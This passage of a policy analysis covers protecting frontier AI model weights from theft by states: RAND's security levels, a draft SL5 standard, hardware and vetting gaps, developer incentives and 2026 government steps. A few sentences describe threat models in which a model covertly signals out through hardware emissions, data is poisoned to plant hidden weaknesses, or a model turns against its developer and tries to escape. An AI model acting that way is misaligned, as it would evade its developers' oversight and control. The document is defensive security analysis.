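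In mid-2024 RAND found that the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for stopping the most capable states, describes gaps that remained two years later. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. The manufacturers' security claims also exclude attackers who can physically tamper with the machine, which a state might do by recruiting a technician. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to guard its own memory, encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and detect tampering.

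Even with perfect hardware, an attacker might combine several permitted operations to extract information that none of them reveals alone. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as in the 2024 research design Ascend-CC, or run only larger blocks of code that experts have verified as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues regard it as an open question whether either would work for training and research, where people constantly try new operations. Confidential computing also can't protect against people who can sign malicious code, or against a back door built into the chip at the factory.

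### Suppliers and staff

A state that cannot break into a developer may be able to tamper with hardware or software the developer buys. RAND cited Stuxnet, malicious software that reached Iran's nuclear facilities through hacked suppliers. At SL4, the developer has to audit the code built into all its hardware, and RAND called network cards and AI chips a particularly large gap. At SL5, the developer has to write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community, and its hardware has to meet a similar standard.

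These rules are hard to follow because so few companies make leading AI chips. A developer that distrusts its supplier may have no other supplier to turn to, and getting new security features into a chip takes years because they must be part of the design before manufacturing starts.

The SL4 list has two programmes for staff. One covers everybody with access to the company's internal network or code. The other covers people with direct access to the weights and matches the US Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5, nobody may work on the system alone, and people who handle sensitive material get physical protection to make them harder to threaten.

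Even government vetting misses some spies. RAND's examples of spies include Ana Montes, who worked for American military intelligence while spying for Cuba, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who spied for Moscow. A private company can vet less thoroughly because it cannot search intelligence files. Vetting should reduce the number of spies a developer hires, but the developer has to rely on the rule against working alone to guard against those that vetting misses.

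Copying the government's methods would also be difficult. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argued that American security clearances take too long for AI companies. Many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens and may be impossible to replace. She also thought the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Getting engineers to live beside remote data centres would be hard too; she said none of them want to go.

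### A disconnected network, except in production

At SL5, RAND would keep weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users. Training and any research that needs direct access to the weights would take place on that network. A hacker could not steal the weights from that network over the internet and would need an accomplice inside, tampered equipment or some other physical route.

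Work on the disconnected network would be slow and inconvenient. Several people would have to approve anything that leaves, whether on a disk or on paper, and no more than 50 gigabytes could leave per month. Guards would inspect devices closely, perhaps every week, for drill holes and swapped cables. If the system broke down, engineers could not plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if the repair was urgent. If they lost an encryption key, the data would be unrecoverable.

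The monthly allowance adds up to 600 gigabytes per year, or 30 per cent of a 2-terabyte model, whereas RAND's suggested limit on network connections at SL4 is 5 per cent. The main protection is the review of each transfer, together with a rule that each storage device can hold at most a hundredth of the weights, so a thief would have to get many devices past several reviewers. If the reviewers became careless, the allowance alone would not provide much protection.

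A public service needs outside connections, so it cannot run on this network. RAND proposed running it on tamper-proof modules similar to those that guard the internet's most important encryption keys. A module would hold the weights and could run or fine-tune the model, but would have no function for exporting the weights. Its hardware would enforce this, so even the developer's own staff could not bypass it.

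RAND knew of no such module in 2024 and listed basic questions about how one would work. A large model runs on many chips at once, so modules would have to exchange data quickly without exposing it. A developer would also need a safe way to copy weights to new modules when demand rises. Even a perfect module would not stop customers from distilling the model.

### The SL5 Standard for AI Security

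The standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in May 2026 is the most detailed public plan for reaching SL5. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 and led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner. About 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. Those who asked to be acknowledged include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. Acknowledgement does not mean that they endorse the whole text or that their employers have promised to follow it.

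Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version of their requirements therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. It adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use, and groups the added requirements into network, physical, machine, personnel and supply-chain security.

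The standard is designed mainly for a developer whose models are close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to earn a growing share of its income from research its models do internally, rather than from serving customers. This assumption lets them design a network with no outside connections and no parts the public can reach, which avoids the problem of the public service. A developer that earns most of its income from customers would need a separate system to serve them, and the standard does not explain how to protect top models there.

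#### Enclaves within an isolated network

The isolated network can link several buildings, including city offices, over encrypted connections. At each end of a connection, data must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the data.

Within this network, the weights stay in smaller areas called Weight Enclaves, along with every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave is in a single building and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. No network cable may directly connect two enclaves, so transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several data centres, which normally requires constant exchanges of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training might still work with one delivery of drives per day.

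Inside an enclave, researchers can run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. The standard bans interactive work there, so researchers can't type a command, look at the result and immediately try something else, as they often do. They can experiment more freely outside the enclaves. AI systems that design their own experiments also run them outside, on machines with limited privileges.

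#### Buildings and people

The whole network must be in hardened rooms built to the applicable parts of the rules American intelligence agencies use for secret material. Entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that a nearby attacker may be able to decode, so these rooms need shielding. Racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, strong enough to cut a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. A model might otherwise be able to send messages by varying the signals its hardware gives off.

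Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the hardened rooms without an escort, and they must go in pairs. Everyone fills in a private version of the form the American government uses for security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues call the programme the strongest imitation of government vetting that private companies could feasibly run, but doubt that it is enough.

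#### What the draft leaves open

| Point | RAND's SL5 list (2024) | SL5 Standard, version 0.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Weights, against theft | Weights, research, inputs and outputs, against theft, tampering and disruption |
| Public service | In modules that did not yet exist | None from inside the isolated network |
| Outgoing data | 50 gigabytes per month from the isolated network | A hardware limit on each enclave, with no figure |
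| Independent security layers | Eight | No number stated |
| Repeat screening of people closest to the weights | Every six months, from SL3 upwards | Every 13 months, with intensive monitoring |
| Approval of secure sites | Government accreditation not necessary | The company's own security chief or site manager |

The standard protects more than RAND's list does, but is less specific in places. It sets no figure for the output limit, so two developers could both claim to follow the standard even if weights could leave one of them a hundred times faster than the other. Thiergart and colleagues did not set a figure because it depends on the size of the model and the expected attackers. They have also not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which greatly affects the cost.

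They also question whether a company's certification of its own sites means much. Other open questions are how to screen foreign staff fairly and how much employee monitoring is legal in states such as California and Illinois.

The standard requires developers to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on their models, such as training examples that plant a secret weakness. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. For now, developers would have to hold new data in a separate area, check it as well as they can, and fund research into better methods.

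Later versions are meant to add the many ordinary controls that SL5 also needs and a detailed comparison with the American military's rules for secret cloud systems. The group will probably also address AI models that turn against their developer. It expects defences against states to provide much of the protection against such models, since a model trying to escape also has to get past the output limit.

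#### Adoption and pilots

No developer is publicly known to have adopted the standard. The nearest thing to a pilot is a project by Thiergart's team, which is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to a profile of her by MATS, a research training programme. Neither the developers' names nor any results are public. Anthropic is separately testing how far isolation would reduce productivity. Results from either project would be valuable because estimates of these drawbacks still rest mostly on opinion.

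### From 2024 to 2026

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly for technical reasons. It did not think anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and important parts of its SL5 list still needed development.

A year later, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures. She based this on her own contact with the industry, not on audits. The Institute for Security and Technology also says, on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice does not reach SL5. It expects that, on the default path, AI will automate AI research before any developer reaches that level.

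The draft standard gives developers specific requirements to build to, but it does not show that SL5 is now achievable. Some of the necessary chips do not exist, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether they will be ready in time.

*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, suggests that the hardware gap remains large. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts which work would do most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights, much like the one RAND proposed, ranked eighth. The agenda calls for somebody to "design and build" the module, so it was still a proposal two years after RAND's report.

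Neither project was among the ten most cost-effective, a ranking that also considers how hard the work is and how much others are already doing. Both may therefore be very valuable but either difficult or already receiving some attention. Government-backed background checks for private staff ranked tenth on that list. The experts' top priority by importance was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, which suggests they do not expect companies to solve the problem with engineering alone.

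These rankings are rough. Only 14 people attended the workshop that refined and scored the options, and some of the people who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this conflict and had independent reviewers check for bias. The conflict matters less for the two hardware projects than for the recommendations on testing and auditing.

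RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, also thinks that reaching SL5 will take deliberate effort, and proposes a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Thiergart (2025) suggests that the government could reward developers for better security, for instance with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules.

### Whether partial protection is worth the cost

Some security practitioners believe that no commercial system in use could withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state, and some of RAND's experts believed that no system of any kind could. They can point to Stuxnet, to spies inside American intelligence, and to spyware that infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. A top-priority operation can try all these routes at once. If it would succeed even against SL5, then SL5 would slow research, cost a great deal and give the developer false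 confidence.

Others think making theft slower and more expensive is worthwhile even if a state could eventually succeed. Thiergart (2025) called SL5 very hard but was sure that developers could make attacks "a lot more expensive". If a developer can stop a state's standard operations, the state has to use one of its few top-priority teams, which then cannot attack something else, and some states will decide that the model is not worth it.

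Delaying a theft is also useful. Epoch AI estimates a four-month lead over free models, so a theft that takes eight months would get the thief nothing better than a free model. Against that kind of theft, the defence only has to hold for longer than the model's lead.

The two sides can both be right, since a defence that would eventually fail may still be worth building. Their real disagreement is about how much cost and delay each measure adds for an attacker. The case looks strongest for isolation and hardware output limits, because they restrict a thief even if the developer has missed flaws in its software. It is weaker for vetting, because a patient state needs to recruit only one person in the right job.

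The argument from delay does not apply well to sabotage. An attacker who wants to ruin a training run may need to introduce only a small change, and a limit on outgoing data does not prevent that. Thiergart (2025) argued that sabotage becomes more tempting when two countries are close to automating AI research, since even a short setback might decide which of them wins.

Developers also cannot wait until this dispute is settled, because secure buildings and new chips take years. The task force proposes preparing the slowest parts now and deciding later whether to switch to SL5. That costs less than full SL5, and most researchers could work much as before in the meantime. But a developer would still have to pay for shielded buildings and special chips without knowing whether they would stop state attackers.

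## Why security improved slowly and unevenly

RAND wrote in 2024 that adequate protection for weights would take investments "starting today". More than two years later, no developer had shown outsiders that it had reached even SL3, and developers' commitments still varied widely. Six explanations are plausible. Some would explain why every developer was slow, and others why some developers were ahead of others. The obstacles to SL3 are much smaller than those to SL4 and SL5, so an explanation can apply to one level but not another.

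| Proposed cause | Explains slow progress to SL3 | Explains slow progress beyond SL3 | Explains differences between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong security slows research, and a company that pays for it alone falls behind | Partly | Well | Poorly |
| Much of the harm from theft falls on the public | Partly | Well | Partly |
| Buildings, chips and vetted staff take years | Poorly | Well | Partly |
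| Outsiders cannot verify a level | Partly | Partly | Only why the differences last |
| Companies lack classified intelligence | Poorly | Partly | Poorly |
| Companies started from different positions | Poorly | Partly | Well for ability, poorly for promises |

These conclusions are matters of judgement, because developers do not publish what they spend on protecting weights or how much research time they lose to it. Those figures would settle much of the argument.

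### The cost of acting alone

From SL3 upwards, many controls slow research. A developer that adopts them alone falls behind its competitors, but if all the leading developers adopted them, their relative positions would stay roughly the same.

Suppose a developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival and SL4 would slow its research by 20 per cent. Over ten months, it would lose its lead because it would make only eight months' worth of progress at its old pace while the rival made ten.

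*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how to get developers to adopt better security, argues that competitive pressure can discourage a company from investing in security at all if it believes its rivals are not doing so. The study cites former employees of frontier developers who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow down. Former employees may have grievances, but they are among the few people who have seen from the inside how these companies weigh security against speed.

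The three leading developers all take rivals' conduct into account in their policies. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said that if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations to the industry, among them SL4 for some models, but the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

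Google DeepMind no longer warns that its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", but it can still judge its security adequate on the grounds that its protections match those of its rivals.

OpenAI's clause is the strictest. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. But OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to overall risk, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

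These clauses are good evidence that the companies expect the problem, but weaker evidence that it has held security back so far. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It also introduced its ASL-3 protections alone, at what it considered reasonable cost. OpenAI slowed some of its training in August 2026 to improve containment and still had its new model ready for release in September, although slowing some training for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than working permanently at SL4.

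The disadvantage of acting alone therefore explains the lack of SL4 and SL5 better than it explains the slow progress to SL3. It also explains little of why developers differ in security, because the leading ones all compete with each other.

### Harm that falls on the public

Even a developer with no competitors would have too little reason to protect its weights, because the public would bear much of the harm from a stolen model.

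Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion, and a $1 billion security programme would reduce the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The developer can expect to save $500 million, so the programme is a bad investment for its shareholders. Society as a whole can expect to save $5 billion, five times the programme's cost.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from other industries. Mitch and colleagues examined American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care, and found that the bodies behind them acted because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. One regime, the security standard for payment cards, came from the industry itself. That exception fits the explanation, since card companies and banks bear much of the cost of card fraud and can impose rules on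 the shops that handle card numbers. The people whom a stolen AI model might harm cannot impose rules on its developer.

The main weakness of this argument is that nobody knows how much of the harm would fall on the public. As Mitch and colleagues acknowledge, there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI developer causing serious harm to society, whereas regulators of nuclear plants had a clearer idea of what could go wrong. They also set out the opposing argument that companies already want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, and have the money and skill to do so. That is persuasive about ordinary criminals but less so about states, because the extra protection is expensive and a state that steals a model quietly may do the company little commercial damage.

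This explains some of the differences between developers. A company that sells access to a closed model loses more from theft than one that gives its models away, so it has a stronger private incentive to pay for protection.

### Years to build, months to a new threshold

SL5 requires buildings, chips and vetted staff that take years to prepare. The first version of the standard by Thiergart and colleagues lists 43 controls that need this kind of long preparation. Dangerous capabilities develop much faster. In 2026, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months.

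This explains the absence of SL5 well but that of SL3 poorly. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, specifies the level as 262 controls adapted from NIST's general catalogue. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them for a developer to introduce step by step within six to 12 months. On that estimate, a developer that started when the levels first came out in May 2024 could have finished by May 2025.

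The estimate may be optimistic, as no developer has publicly tested it. Developers also lacked this detailed list until August 2026, so they would have had to work out many of the controls themselves. But even if the work took twice as long as RAND's upper figure, a developer that started early would have finished by mid-2026.

Companies may have been able to foresee how soon they would need the protection. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, told Congress in June 2026 that the latest models' hacking skills were in line with long-term trends and should not have surprised anyone (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). In early 2025, for example, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent within a year, and the leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80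 per cent.

Meserole's evidence on hacking itself is harder to interpret. An AI agent found one flaw in a widely used database in 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with AI in spring 2025, and Google's agent had found about 20 by that summer. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands. These counts cannot establish a trend because they come from projects of very different sizes, but the last increase looks more sudden than Meserole suggested. The direction of change was still predictable, and a developer that needed a year's notice to reach SL3 had that much warning.

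### Security that outsiders cannot verify

A customer can compare two models by using them but has no way to compare how well their developers guard the weights. A developer that spends heavily on security therefore gains little business or public credit over one that only claims to. Developers also have no good way to check each other's claims, so any agreement to improve together is hard to sustain.

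A lack of reliable information about rivals makes it difficult for OpenAI to use the clause in its policy that permits weaker protection, and for Anthropic to use the clause in its own that requires stronger protection. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it can rigorously confirm that a rival lacks them. It could test whether a rival's chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but it could hardly test whether one of the rival's engineers can copy the weights. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only when it has "strong evidence" that all of them can make a convincing case for safety, and it adds that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

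A third clause could gradually raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could introduce that safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. This clause, too, works only for safeguards that the competitor reveals.

Security is hard to verify partly because developers choose to reveal less than they could without helping thieves. Some secrecy is justified. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) omits some details, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's current protections. But developers could let an independent team attempt a theft and then publish the level of attacker the team imitated and whether it succeeded.

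The lack of verification helps to explain why some companies' security remains worse than others', since customers and investors cannot penalise a weakness they do not know about. It does not explain why the companies' security came to differ.

### Missing intelligence

Developers usually don't know which foreign services are targeting them or how, though intelligence agencies may. Gekker and colleagues report that experts they consulted consistently described states actively targeting American AI capabilities. They add that these attackers coordinate their campaigns and share tools, while defenders often work in isolation.

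Better intelligence would help a developer decide where to spend first. For example, if an intelligence agency warned that a foreign service had tampered with one model of network card, the developer could replace those cards now and inspect its other hardware later. Without the warning, it has to treat every card as equally suspect or ignore the problem.

Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance among their priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness, which suggests that they considered it both valuable and neglected. But companies do not need secret information to reach SL3. RAND has published the controls, and the hackers who entered Microsoft's email exploited the lack of multifactor login, a well-known precaution.

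Google, Microsoft and Amazon run large cloud services, so they see attacks on many customers and can learn from them. This may give them a modest advantage over younger developers, but no public evidence shows how much it has helped them protect weights.

### Different starting points

Google had decades of security experience before it trained its first large language model, and it designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. It can change a chip or a building if it decides the cost is worthwhile. A young developer that rents servers has to persuade its cloud provider to make such changes, and the provider has other customers and may also be a competitor. Anthropic has been in that position for most of its existence and is only now building its own data centres.

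Age also has disadvantages, because a large company accumulates forgotten systems and old accounts, such as the one the hackers used to enter Microsoft. A start-up can design its network around the weights from the beginning, and it has fewer people and fewer habits to change.

Staff at developers that publish their weights are used to sharing models. If such a developer decides to keep a more dangerous model closed, it may need security controls that it never had reason to build.

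These starting points explain well what companies are able to do, but much less of what they promise. Google was the most able to protect its models, yet in 2025 it recommended only SL2 for models that could help with weapons. That same year Anthropic, which had fewer resources and rented its servers, activated a standard meant to stop most criminal groups.

Different beliefs about the danger probably explain part of this gap. Mitch and colleagues note that some companies have questioned whether their models need robust security, and quote Meta's then chief AI scientist, who in 2023 called fears of a threat to society "preposterously ridiculous". They also found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on various security standards and set different thresholds for stronger protection. Two equally capable companies would end up with different security if they held different beliefs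 and used different standards.

### Whether slow hardening was proportionate

All six explanations assume that security should have improved faster. The opposing view is that developers were right to wait. Adopting SL4 in 2023 would have slowed a company's research for years to protect models that gave a thief little dangerous help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and proportional protection implies weaker protection for weaker models. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof leave society exposed.

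The second part of this argument is that even perfect security would have limited benefit, because open-weight models are about four months behind the leading models, by Epoch AI's estimate.

The argument is convincing for the models of 2023 and early 2024. It became weaker in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. By 2026 the argument was hard to defend for the best models.

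R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes the first month of testing Anthropic's Mythos system under restricted access, when about 50 organisations used it to find more than 10,000 zero-days that it rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Many of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners, who benefit from impressive results, but Mozilla's fixes are more concrete evidence that the flaws were real.

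A thief with Mythos's weights could have searched for the same flaws while defenders were still repairing them. Four months is long enough to fix a great deal of software, so security still has value in this case despite the narrow gap between closed and open models, provided that defenders get access first and use the time.

The argument from proportion also has a problem with timing. Suppose a developer begins work on SL3 on the day its tests reveal a dangerous capability. RAND estimates that the work takes six to 12 months, but Epoch estimates that a free model catches up in about four, so the protection would arrive too late to matter for the model that prompted it. A developer that wants protection in proportion to the danger has to start before the danger appears, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for evidence. For SL5, it would have to start years earlier.

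Distillation gives the opposing view more support, because it works even when the weights are well guarded. Meserole warned Congress that a distilled model lacks the original's safeguards, and that anyone can misuse it once a rival publishes it. But this argument is weakest for the most dangerous models. If a developer restricts access to them, as Anthropic did with Mythos, distillers have few outputs to train on, and stealing the weights becomes the more attractive option.

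### RAND's four compliance models

Mitch and colleagues looked for arrangements that would make developers adopt common security requirements and let someone check the result. They developed four approaches by studying other industries and conducting 17 interviews in early 2025 with people from government, AI companies and the security industry.

| Approach | Basis and checks | Main strength | Main weakness |
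|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department; inspections, audits and government break-in tests | Covers every high-risk developer and could demand protection against states | Heaviest cost, and may slow innovation or favour large companies |
| Authorisation for federal use | Federal purchasing rules; outside assessors and regular scans for flaws | Government business is an incentive, and companies can decline | Misses developers that don't sell to the government; strict rules may drive others away |
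| Industry certification | A consortium of developers; outside audits and a public register | Draws on the companies' expertise and may win more willing compliance | Weak reasons to join, so the requirements may be lenient |
| Self-regulation with government support | Voluntary help with standards, intelligence, testing and vetting | No compulsory burden, and help with problems companies can't solve alone | Relies on market forces, so security is likely to stay uneven |

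For example, a developer might let any of 30 engineers copy its weights without a second person's approval, even though the applicable standard forbids this.

Under government enforcement, inspectors could find the problem in an audit and order the company to correct it. If the company did not, the regulator could impose rising penalties, suspend its operations and publish the failure. Under the federal scheme, an assessor could find the problem, but at worst the company would lose its authorisation, and it could still sell the model to customers outside the federal government. Under industry certification, the consortium could remove the company from its register and announce why. Under self-regulation, nobody would necessarily look for the problem. A government team might notice it if the company had asked for a test, but could not force the company to fix it.

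Mitch and colleagues rate government enforcement highest for security and compliance, and self-regulation lowest, based on their own judgement. They warn that the regimes they studied reflect political compromises as well as deliberate design, and should not be copied as best practice. They do not say which approach is best, and think the choice depends mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is likely to become and whether market incentives are enough to contain the risk.

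If the disadvantage of acting alone is a major reason for slow progress, government enforcement has a clear benefit, because it places the same burden on American rivals at the same time. It cannot bind developers in China, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could give foreign competitors an advantage. That objection has some merit, but a developer that loses its weights to a foreign state gives that state's companies a larger advantage than a modest slowdown would.

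The federal scheme's influence on a company depends on how much business the company does with the government. A company that earned 2 per cent of its revenue from the government would have little reason to accept a 20 per cent slowdown in research to keep that revenue. It might accept SL2 or SL3 to keep it, but probably not SL4.

Industry certification addresses verification most directly and is the least politically difficult option. However, the company with the weakest security has the strongest reason to stay out. If all the other leading developers joined, its absence would suggest that its security was weak, so the first few members matter a great deal. Supported self-regulation would help most with intelligence and vetting, which companies cannot easily provide for themselves, and could be combined with any of the other three options.

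### Other proposals for checking security

Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards organisations could do this voluntarily until governments set up such bodies. But it admits that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of external review it wants. The experts behind Gekker and colleagues' agenda seem to agree, since they ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance and specifications for the most demanding test attacks second in cost-effectiveness.

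*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that circulated in November, would place independent examiners inside the companies, as the government already does at major banks and nuclear plants. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the security agencies would first write a common scale of hazards, with required safeguards for each level, and publish it within six months. The scale would tie how well a developer must protect a model to how dangerous the model is, a link that RAND deliberately left out. Resident examiners would also see daily practice, which is easier to neglect between annual audits. But six months is very little time for several agencies to agree on safeguards when RAND's experts could not agree about the upper levels.

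Hardware could provide some of the evidence. The security company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties weights to approved hardware. In principle, a developer could then prove to others where its weights can run. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. Even a working version would cover only one part of SL3, and could not reveal whether an authorised engineer was about to misuse approved hardware.

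### Steps taken by December 2026

The American government's main step in 2026 dealt more with testing models than with protecting their weights. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to R&D World, the arrangement is voluntary and applies to models that score high enough on a classified test of hacking ability. With this access, officials may learn earlier which weights are worth stealing, but a developer could take part fully without changing its own security.

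Outsiders cannot tell whether the arrangement includes any security requirements. In August, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic its framework for assessing cybersecurity risks, but did not plan to publish the details. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) found in mid-October that the framework was still unpublished and its coverage of models unclear. Secrecy about the hacking tests may be sensible, but if the framework also sets security requirements, keeping them secret prevents developers from earning public credit for meeting them.

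On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged Washington to treat developers' security as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision".

Illinois has gone further than the federal government. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July, will require large frontier developers from 1 January 2027 to adopt safeguards against the theft, tampering and unauthorised use of model weights. California's law, by contrast, mainly requires developers to publish what they do. The Illinois law's effect will depend on how strictly the state judges what counts as a safeguard. As of December, the state had not yet had a chance to enforce it.

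The industry's main joint effort is the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have all signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had also published security guidance and allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in its first three years or so. According to the guidance, frontier AI needs familiar practices, such as layered defences, access controls and test attacks, more than new ones. That is reasonable for SL3 but less so for SL5, because some of the hardware SL5 requires does not exist yet.

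The information-sharing agreement is probably the Forum's most useful contribution, because a company that learns how attackers got into a rival can close the same route. But members can share only what they know, and the agreement does not include xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, which suggests that legal caution still limits the exchange. The research budget is also small compared with what attackers may spend. RAND's scale assumes a budget of up to $10 million for a single standard operation by a capable state, about as much as the six companies have jointly allocated through the Forum, although each also spends its own money on security.

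The Forum's work most resembles the fourth of RAND's approaches, self-regulation with some cooperation. It could become the basis for industry certification, since the Forum already brings six large developers together. The Forum would first need a common standard, auditors with access to members' systems and a willingness to name a member that failed.
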